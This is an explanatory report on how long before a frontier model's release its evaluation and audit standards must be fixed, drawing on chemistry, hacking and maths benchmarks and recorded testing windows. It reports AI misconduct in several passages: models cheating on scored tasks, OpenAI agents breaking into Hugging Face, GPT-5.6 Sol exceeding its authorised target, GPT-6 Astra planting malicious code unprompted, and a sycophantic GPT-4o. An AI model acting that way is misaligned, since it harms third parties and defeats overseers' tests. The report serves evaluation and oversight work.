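# When AI evaluation standards and audit benchmarks should be finalised relative to frontier model release

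## What has to be finished, and which release counts?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability level of their time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test them to find out what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. Any such structured test is an evaluation. Customers, insurers and governments also want to rely on the results, which requires some written agreement on what to test, how to test it and what should happen if a model performs badly or proves too good at something dangerous. Evaluation standards cover tests of a model, while audit standards cover independent checks on the developer, its practices and its claims.

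Such agreements take time to write, and developers release new models every few months. Whoever writes a standard can settle it before a model exists, while people are testing the model, or after it is on sale. A standard is final if a numbered version was fixed before anyone knew the results it will judge. A final standard does not have to be public. For example, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme at NIST, the US national standards institute, that keeps the test data away from the models until the test itself.

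A standard has at least five parts: the risk it measures, the test protocol, the test questions, the threshold and the audit criteria. Different people write them, and the parts need not be finished at the same time.

### Five parts of one chemistry test

In autumn 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of how much AI models help with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale developed it with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, which was called CAISI until that autumn.

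The first step in building DualChem was to choose which risk to measure. Government testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union call this the measurement construct, the specific concept or capability that a test should capture. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define it precisely before they develop or run anything. DualChem's construct is "uplift" in ambiguous cases, meaning how much a novice gains from a language model when the same procedure could yield a good material or a bad one. By Scale's own account, earlier chemistry tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, and a model could look quite safe on those while helping freely with questions whose purpose is unclear. Choosing a construct doesn't require a finished model, so it can be done very early.

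The test protocol is the written rules for running and scoring an evaluation. It covers which tools the model gets, how large a budget, how many attempts, and what the testers do about cheating. In chemistry, the rule on refusals matters a great deal. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and refusals lower a model's score without reducing its ability in chemistry. OpenAI's policy is to test a version that almost never refuses, equipped with the best scaffolds available at the time (a scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps). The policy appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, compares twelve developers' policies for handling severe risks.

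Someone can write "the best available at the time" into a rule years ahead, but no one knows which setup that means until the model arrives. The institutes' guidance therefore says that scoring criteria and graders should always stay the same across models, while prompts and settings may have to vary, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what it could do with a good one. The guidance also lets evaluators refine a scoring rubric after seeing early outputs, provided they document each change. But it calls preregistration best practice, meaning that the evaluators review and approve the experiments before they start to set up the model. These two pieces of advice conflict somewhat. Evaluators can probably follow both by tuning the protocol on practice questions, logging what they changed, and then freezing it for the run that counts.

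Experts curated DualChem's 600 test questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale keeps the questions from developers, which makes DualChem a held-out test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. This problem is closely related to contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Scale has scored about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%.

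DualChem does not establish whether 67% is too much, because that judgement requires a threshold, the result at which a stated consequence follows. Developers have mostly written their own thresholds. In the versions that METR compared in December 2025 (some developers have revised theirs since), a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Before deployment, xAI requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test.

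These thresholds measure different things. A model that knows a great deal of dangerous chemistry but reliably declines to share it would cross OpenAI's threshold while satisfying xAI's criterion. Both companies wrote their thresholds before DualChem came out, so someone would have to work out which DualChem score, if any, corresponds to "meaningful help". OpenAI's fixed reference year is an advantage for an early standard because the comparison does not change as ordinary tools improve.

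Audit criteria come last in this example, though an auditor would want them early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. A chemistry auditor might never rerun the 600 questions, but would check whether the developer tested the same model it went on to sell, whether the testers had a version without refusals, whether anyone trained the model on the questions, who paid the testers, and whether the developer did what its threshold required.

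Much of this information is missing from published reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. The scores cover only reporting, so some of the underlying work may have been better than they suggest, but an auditor cannot check criteria against unreported facts.

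### From training run to update

"Before release" sounds like a date. To see why it is several, it helps to follow a model through its life.

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to follow instructions, and then adds safeguards, saving snapshots along the way. The *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of frontier developers, places tests of maximum capability after instruction training and before the safeguards are added, when the model is at its most capable. Tests of the safeguards come after they are added, and again whenever the developer changes the training data or the safeguards, or gives the model a new tool. So a test of what a model knows about chemistry has to be ready sooner than a test of how often it refuses, even when both concern the same model and the same danger.

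Internal deployment often follows, when the company's own staff begin to use the model for real work. Brundage and colleagues count this as deployment, and point out that a developer may keep some dangerous systems for internal use only, so that no public release would trigger a check. Outside testing may overlap with internal use. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, works before release on snapshots as close as possible to the version customers will get, and also requests a version without safety filters. The time such groups have with the model is called the access window.

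After that, many developers open the model to selected partners, sometimes with fewer guardrails than the public version will have. Public release is when customers or the public can first use it. Developers then add tools, train the model further and release cheaper variants. Brundage and colleagues warn that an initially accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, lets its engineers use it from 10 March, gives outside testers access on 1 April, admits twenty partner companies on 20 April and releases it to the public on 15 May. A chemistry test finalised on 10 April is ready five weeks before the public release and ten days before the partners get access, but nine days after the outside testers start and a month after the engineers do. It is also too late to inform any decision about whether to continue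 training.

Developers' own policies do not agree on which step counts. The comparison by METR includes checks at almost every point.

| Step | Developer | What the policy attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| End of a training run | Magic | Above 50% on a coding benchmark, the company must adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests before substantial further development |
| Development, whatever the release plans | OpenAI | Safeguards for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold |
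| Internal use | OpenAI | Coverage of agents that substantially raise the capability frontier, even if only staff use them |
| First external deployment | Google DeepMind | A risk assessment |
| Major updates | Amazon | A new evaluation before the update |
| The calendar | Naver | An evaluation each quarter as a goal, sooner if performance has risen sixfold |

Even "first external deployment" is ambiguous. On a literal reading, the twenty partners in the example are external, which moves Google DeepMind's date from May to April. Magic's policy is unusual in covering late tests. If a model passes the coding score before adequate dangerous-capability tests exist, the company commits to halting further development until they do.

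### Who writes what

A benchmark, such as DualChem, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that people use to compare models. Its score does not by itself determine whether a model passes or fails.

A conformance test checks whether a product or process meets a written standard, yes or no. The test can only be as definite as the standard's requirements. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have a technical specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary, it offers guidelines but leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because these vary from system to system. An assessor could use such a document to check that a developer had a sensible procedure for evaluating quality, but not to fail a model because its knowledge of chemistry was too advanced.

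An audit standard contains the criteria and procedures that an independent auditor uses to judge a developer's models, practices or claims. Brundage and colleagues separate auditing from standard-setting, so an auditor can hold a company to its own policies, the law or industry best practice. They add that checking a company's claims is of little use when the claims are trivial, so the quality of an audit depends on whoever wrote the standard.

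The laboratories write most of the thresholds and many of the tests. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Academics contribute public benchmarks and reporting methods, including *Audit Cards*.

Government institutes have concentrated on protocols. In January 2026 the US centre released a draft of voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks and invited comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The international network's guidance followed in July and builds on that draft. The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps human novices, or the interpretation of results. In the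 chemistry case, that excludes xAI's refusal rate, the novice studies that would most directly check OpenAI's "High" level, and what 67% means.

Formal standards bodies write documents that many countries and industries can adopt, and so far these have stayed general. Evaluators have begun to write their own rules through associations such as the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest, independence of analysis and disclosure. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, never accepts funding that depends on the results and does not let developers redact unfavourable findings. It also worked with xAI on the biology and chemistry test behind the 1-in-20 criterion, so the same small group of specialists can help to write the rules for evaluators and work with developers on the tests.

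Nobody can declare a chemistry standard finished. Scale and CAISSI hold the questions, the institutes advise on the protocol, the developers set the thresholds, and the evaluators' association has rules for how its members work. Each of them has to decide when to stop drafting, and stopping too early or too late does harm.

A standard finished after the developer has decided to release a model cannot inform that decision. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in the summer of 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. It is unclear whether earlier tests would have caught the problem, but by August the framework could only apply to later releases.

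A test finished early may measure the wrong thing. NIST left specific testing methods out of its outline for a draft international standard on AI testing because the methods were changing too quickly. The chemistry test is a smaller example of the same difficulty. Scale and the US centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and could have frozen a set of questions soon afterwards. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the result that surprised her most was that models flag a question as dual-use and then answer it anyway. A test designed before anyone thought to look for that might not have recorded it, so waiting may well have produced a better test. But by the time the test came out, developers had already built all of the roughly 30 models that Scale scored.

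## How long before release must a test be ready?

The latest useful date for finishing a test is the model's planned release date minus the time needed to run the test and act on the results. Testers need time to set up the test on the new model, run it and interpret the results. The developer then needs time to fix any problems they find, and the testers need time to check the fixes. After that, someone has to read the results and decide whether to release the model.

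The test must be ready *s* + *t* + *f* + *d* weeks before release, where *s* is the time for set-up, *t* for testing, *f* for fixing and retesting, and *d* for the decision. If, hypothetically, set-up takes one week, testing four, fixing and retesting two, and the decision one, the test must be ready 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8 weeks before release. If a repair fails its retest, another round of fixing and retesting adds two weeks.

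In the earlier invented example, a model finishes training on 1 March and is released to the public on 15 May. The test has to be ready by 20 March, eight weeks before release. But outside testers get the model only on 1 April and finish setting up and testing on 6 May, which leaves nine days for work that needs three weeks. Having the test ready in January would not have helped, because the testers could not have run it without the model, so the developer also has to grant access by 20 March.

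The parts of the standard have slightly different deadlines. The test questions have to exist on 20 March. The protocol can stay open until 27 March, because the testers learn during set-up which prompts and tools suit the model. The threshold should also be set by 27 March, because results come in from then on and anyone still choosing a threshold will know which side of it the model falls on. Before set-up starts, auditors have to tell the testers about any particular records they want kept, because the testers can't go back and log prompts they tried and discarded.

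Building the test comes before all of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that tests hacking skills, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. To have such a test ready on 20 March, its builders would have to start the previous October. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, needed about 15 hours and $168 for a median run, and AISI recorded 12 attempts. Testers can run attempts side by side, so the measurement may take only a day or two, plus however long people need to work out what the model did.

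The deadline also depends on which release the developer counts back from. The invented developer admits twenty partner companies on 20 April, and eight weeks before that is 23 February, when the model is still in training. Whether the earlier date matters depends on the risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious risk only once many people have the model. Tests for that risk can therefore come close to the public release. A model that acts on its own in unexpected ways, deceives its testers, or would be valuable to a sophisticated thief can do harm before any release. For those risks, the developer has to count back from internal use or earlier and test snapshots during training. The Forum describes testing snapshots as a technical challenge that needs more research.

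### Is four weeks of testing realistic?

The Forum reports that developers can use automated benchmarks to compare a new model with earlier ones within days, which is often enough when the new model is only a little better. Testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if the first findings look worrying.

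AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, sets out three tiers of testing. Light automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the write-up. If they turn up something surprising, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks on the model's safeguards. If those results are also concerning, they bring in domain experts and sometimes run studies with human participants, which can take several weeks. If "several" means three and each tier waits for the one before, the full sequence takes five to seven weeks.

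AISI called these tiers an ideal that it was still working towards, and automation has probably shortened some of the steps since. Two weeks is enough for a harmless model, but if first-tier tests reveal something alarming, the developer needs another month or so and learns this only after setting the launch date.

Developers arguably need not wait for the full sequence. They can install safeguards strong enough for the worst result they think plausible, let a limited group use the model, and finish the detailed tests in parallel. The Forum describes some developers as doing this. Most of the testing then no longer has to be finished before this first release, and the early users may find problems that the testers missed. But the approach works only if the developer can withdraw the model and problems build up slowly enough for someone to notice. The Forum concedes that reversible deployment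 does little against sudden, severe harm. Developers also need a good estimate of the worst plausible result, which the tests are partly meant to provide.

### Twenty business days and the windows testers got

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days of evaluation time as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the AI Act. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators often need at least 20 business days for a substantially novel system. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, includes both passages in a list of testing times.

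Twenty business days is four weeks, the same as the testing step in the invented example. The AEF-1 figure covers the various stages of an evaluation, so it probably includes some of the set-up. Neither passage mentions repairs, retests or the decision. If those took three weeks, a developer who gave testers exactly 20 business days would have to hand over the model seven weeks before release.

The windows on record are mostly much shorter. Except for GPT-6.2 Astra, the entries here come from miclchen's list, which deserves some caution because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, though miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Most entries quote a named evaluator's report or a system card, a developer's published account of a new model's tests and safeguards. The dates for GPT-6.2 Astra come from the tester's own report, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).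 The last column counts Mondays to Fridays and ignores public holidays.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Recorded window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; first access on 10 July | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access from 22 September | 5 at most |
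| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISSI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of simulated attacks | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISSI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
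| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | 15 |

No tester in the table had 20 business days of testing. METR came closest with GPT-5, with 20 weekdays from its first access to the eve of release. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. Six days is enough time to change a safeguard setting or postpone the launch, but probably too little to retrain the model and test it again.

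These figures do not prove that developers broke a rule. The Code's figure concerns evaluation methods and isn't specific to outside testers, and a developer's own staff can start long before anyone else sees the model. AEF-1's figure applies only to substantially novel systems, and GPT-6.2 Astra may not be one, since SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological capability. Many developers don't disclose testing time, so the models on record may have had more or less of it than the rest. Testers may also receive a different snapshot from the released model, and they may not be able to use all the time they are given. Stein and colleagues, as quoted by miclchen, say AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an arrangement that Anthropic itself called "fairly short notice".

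The value of extra testing days also depends on what testers can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) treats these and time as three aspects of access. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators often lack all three. At the lowest of the three access levels they propose, testers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, with minimal information about how it works. At the highest, they can examine its internals and have comprehensive information. Testers may learn less about a model's knowledge of biology from a month with a version that refuses every dangerous question than from a week with one that answers them.

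### One fault, found and fixed in three weeks

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra closely matched the steps of the countdown. SecureBio received the model on Monday 26 October and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Testing, repair and retesting each took about a week, which left four days, including a weekend, for the decision.

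The fault concerned DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to help evade these checks. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and it also uses separate classifiers that detect dangerous biology and can block a request even if the model doesn't refuse. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

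Customers would probably not have noticed the fault at launch, because every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout. But SecureBio regards the model's own refusals as an important extra layer of protection, because someone may find a way around the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

SecureBio could work this fast because its test already existed and it had results from earlier models, so it could see at once that 2.1% looked wrong. If it had needed one more week to prepare the test, and the later intervals had stayed the same, preliminary findings would have arrived on 6 November, the repaired version on 13 November and the final report on 20 November, three days after the launch. OpenAI would have had to postpone the release or ship a repair that nobody outside the company had checked.

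Retesting with the same requests can miss a fault, because a developer that knows which requests exposed it can fix the model's responses to those and leave similar ones untouched. AISI already separates the tasks it uses to tune its prompts from those it uses for testing, to avoid inflating the model's score. Similarly, whoever prepares a test could hold back a second set of questions for the retest. That set has to be ready on the same day as the first, since two weeks is too short to write and review a new one.

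Fixes can also be partial. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, become less resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) and adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. In thezvi's reading, this only partly mitigated the problem. A developer in that position must either try another round of fixes or release the model with a known weakness, and the choice is much easier if the schedule has room for another round.

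### Tests that were not ready

Sometimes the necessary test does not yet exist when an evaluator receives the model. Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating AI models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, which left at most nine weekdays for testing, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

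Apollo's decision seems right, given what it knew. A formal verdict from tests that it did not trust would have misled readers more than no verdict. But the release went ahead, and the lack of a result had the same practical effect as a clean one, because there was no score to which a threshold could apply. Release rules therefore also need to cover cases where there is no trusted result. One way to do this is Magic's policy of halting development if a model gets ahead of the available tests.

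In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. Researchers already knew the trait well, but OpenAI had not made it one of the risks that a release had to clear, so its release checks included no test for it. Setting test deadlines by counting back from the release date helps only with tests that are already required, and a model can pass all of those and still have a fault that users quickly notice.

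The third case is about how to measure uplift. Researchers typically divide volunteers at random into two groups, give one the model and the other only the usual tools, and compare how well they do. Paskov, Wei and colleagues observe in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that such studies increasingly inform decisions about deploying frontier models. The methods are well established, but few people have examined how well they suit frontier AI.

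Official advice on this is only now appearing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide (the "SI" stands for super intelligence), published on 24 November with comments open until 22 February. A week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra after determining that it reached the "High" level for biology and chemistry (also quoted by thezvi), which is a judgement about uplift. Developers had been making such judgements for more than a year without an agreed method, and will continue to at least until the guide is final.

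An earlier guide would have helped, but uplift studies still would not have fit a release schedule, because they need volunteers, a safe stand-in for the dangerous task, and often a laboratory. The Forum calls them extremely resource intensive and suggests running them from time to time to gauge overall risk, without tying each study to a particular model. Similarly, AISI uses studies with people to indicate what level of capability should cause concern, then uses cheaper automated tests to track how close each new model comes to that level.

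The slow study therefore has to finish before the eight weeks begin. Evaluators run it on last year's model and use the results to decide what score on a quick test should count as dangerous. Only the quick test then has to fit between the end of training and the release. The weakness is that a new model may help people in ways that last year's did not, so the same score may no longer correspond to the same amount of help.

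### One model, several scores

A test can also be ready except for its scoring rules. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores the runs in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

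Counting a cheated run as a success raises the estimate and overstates the model's skill, because the model has not done the task. Counting it as a failure lowers the estimate, perhaps too far, because a model that finds a way to fool the scoring may have been able to do the task honestly. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, which is a large gap to leave to someone's discretion.

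Suppose a developer's policy required extra safeguards above 40 hours (another invented number). GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the scoring rules but not under the third. If the developer picks the rule after seeing the results, it is in effect picking the safeguards. Picking before the first run doesn't guarantee a good rule, but it prevents the developer from choosing one to get a particular result. In either case, it is good practice to publish the results under the other rules alongside the official figure, because readers can then see how much depends on the rule.

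The test software can matter just as much. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also reported 62.7% for the same model. The higher score comes from software with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task, and the lower one from ARC Prize's Standard software, which is neutral between providers.

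Customers who will use the model with OpenAI's own tools may care more about the 99.9%, as may anyone worried about what the model can do at its best. Someone comparing it with a rival's model needs the 62.7%, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like figure. A protocol should specify from the start which kind of score counts. Otherwise a threshold of 90% "on ARC-AGI-3" would be ambiguous, and the developer and its critics could each quote a genuine score in their favour.

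Evaluators can settle in advance the choices they already foresee, which now include those about cheating, refusals and the test software. They should not have to fix everything beforehand, since that could force them to keep a broken question. The Forum notes that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover a test's flaws only when they run it. For choices they cannot foresee, they can agree beforehand on who may change the protocol and on publishing the scores under both the old and new rules.

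### After the release

Test results that come too late for the release decision can still prompt a repair. OpenAI corrected the refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra within a week of hearing about them, and could have done the same with a model already on sale, though customers would have been exposed in the meantime. Testing sometimes continues after launch by design. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, while outside testers kept probing it until late June, according to the system card quoted by miclchen. Repairs after release work as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once people have downloaded a copy, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch.

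A late finding can also shape the test for the next model, and a developer that knows exactly what went wrong can sometimes produce that test within one release cycle. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built and ran this test in the seven or eight weeks between the break-in and GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September, whereas AISI spent five months on Zero Energy.

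But a developer's new test may cover only part of the problem. At the end of September, AISI published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without being asked to, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and pushed the code into simulated open-source projects. The older GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such attacks in 6.3% of runs.

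The new model kept within its limits better than the old one on OpenAI's test, but worse on AISI's. Both results may well be correct, because the tests set different tasks and AISI had switched off OpenAI's classifiers for hacking. For most of September, customers had only OpenAI's comparison. AISI had worked on a pre-release version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, already has sections on evaluations by AISI and Apollo. The findings may therefore have reached OpenAI in time, but the public four weeks late.

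People outside the AI industry can also act on late results. Engadget reports that after AISI's work with Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Companies can follow that advice even if the model is already on sale.

Late results allow comparison over time if testers keep the protocol the same. On SecureBio's test of practical virology, GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered about 61% of questions, excluding those it refused. This was roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score and far above human experts' 21.6%. SecureBio could call the change between models modest because it had scored the earlier one in the same way.

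The gap between models was wider in Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market since September, so its result came too late to affect its release, but it showed that the large gain in hacking ability had come with that model and not its successor.

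## What goes wrong when a test is fixed too early?

AISI can still use Zero Energy to see whether cheaper models have caught up with GPT-6 Astra, but the test is saturated, meaning the best models score so high that their success rates no longer show which of them is the better hacker.

A test fixed early can have other problems by the time a model is released. Models may have learned the answers, someone may have found errors in many of the questions, or researchers may have realised that they should have measured something else.

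### Fourteen months from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems that can take an expert weeks. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later record of 13% by GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports one of 38% by GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of a corrected set of 41 private problems, or 97.6%. OpenAI announced that its model had saturated the tier, which seems fair.

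Suppose a standards committee had started work in July 2025, named Tier 4 as its measure of mathematical ability, and taken three years to finish, as formal standards often do. Tier 4 reached saturation 14 months into the drafting, so the committee would have spent the remaining 22 months working on a test that could no longer be used to compare the best models. For the standard to be usable for just two years after its publication in July 2028, the benchmark would have had to last five years, more than four times as long as Tier 4 did.

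The committee would have had no warning from the scores available at the time. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath the models then available could solve. It ran GPT-5 32 times, and the share of problems it solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Including every other run that Epoch had on file, by any model, raised the share to 57%. Epoch guessed that the share would stay below 70% even if it ran all these models again and again. That may well have been right for those models, but the committee would have needed to know how the next ones would do, and it could not have learned that from any number of runs on the old ones.

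Saturation does less harm when a standard uses a benchmark only to mark a threshold. If a standard had required extra safeguards for any model that solves half of Tier 4, evaluators could still apply that rule today, and the best models would all need the safeguards. If the committee chose 50% because serious harm becomes possible at that level, the rule would be working as intended. If it wanted to pick out the one or two most capable models, the rule would have failed, and raising the threshold would not help much because the best models are already within a few points of the maximum score.

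Evaluators can also replace the questions. On 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, Epoch published a new benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

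Since nobody knew the answers when the test came out, there was no answer key to leak. But Epoch AI concedes that the choice of problems is highly subjective, because it reflects the judgement of one mathematician, Thomas Bloom. Replacing a test also makes progress harder to track, because scores on the old and new tests are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the new test and GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the old one, but this does not mean that GPT-6 Astra is worse at mathematics. To put the scores on a common scale, evaluators have to run some of the same models on both tests.

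### Models that have seen the answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and has to write the repair. Hidden tests check whether the repaired code works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when they released a model.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is contamination. Open-source projects, including the repairs, are public, and many developers train their models on them. To find out what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns per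 problem and could change its approach between turns. Each of the three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

This can happen without anyone cheating. In one problem based on the software Django, the hidden tests require a setting named "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting was added around version 4.1 and correctly guessed that the tests would check for it. A programmer who had read Django's release notes would have had the same advantage. But a customer who wants to know how the model will do on private code learns little from a score that partly reflects what the model has read.

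OpenAI showed that models remember some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. A blog post by the company noze gives a rough idea of the possible effect. It reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, fell from 100% to 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have read about the old vulnerabilities, but the replacement problems may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

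Developers can also train models more deliberately on a test's questions or on close imitations. FrontierMath allows a partial check for this. OpenAI funded the benchmark and, before the correction, had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. A model trained on the 28 should do better on them than on the other 20. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 18% and 50% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

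Training on the problems would produce the opposite result, so this counts against the suspicion. It isn't conclusive, because the 20 held-out problems may be easier. Scores from other companies' models on the same two groups would help show whether they are.

NIST has built its AI Technology Evaluation programme around held-out data. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), some participants supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and others supply models. NIST scores every model on a task in the same way and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. It hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually.

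In July 2026 NIST started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and with results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on new data and tasks. These early tests are also not closely related to the dangers that most release decisions depend on. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as its capacity allows, so a developer with a launch date can't count on having a result in time.

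DualChem applies the same idea to a dangerous subject, with 600 held-out chemistry questions. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about. If so, it could presumably write new chemistry questions when the first 600 leak or become too easy. The first set came out about 20 months into the partnership, although part of that time must have gone into working out how to build it.

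Even held-out questions may need replacing eventually. Many commercial models run only on the developer's computers, so each test sends the questions there, and the evaluator must trust the developer not to keep them.

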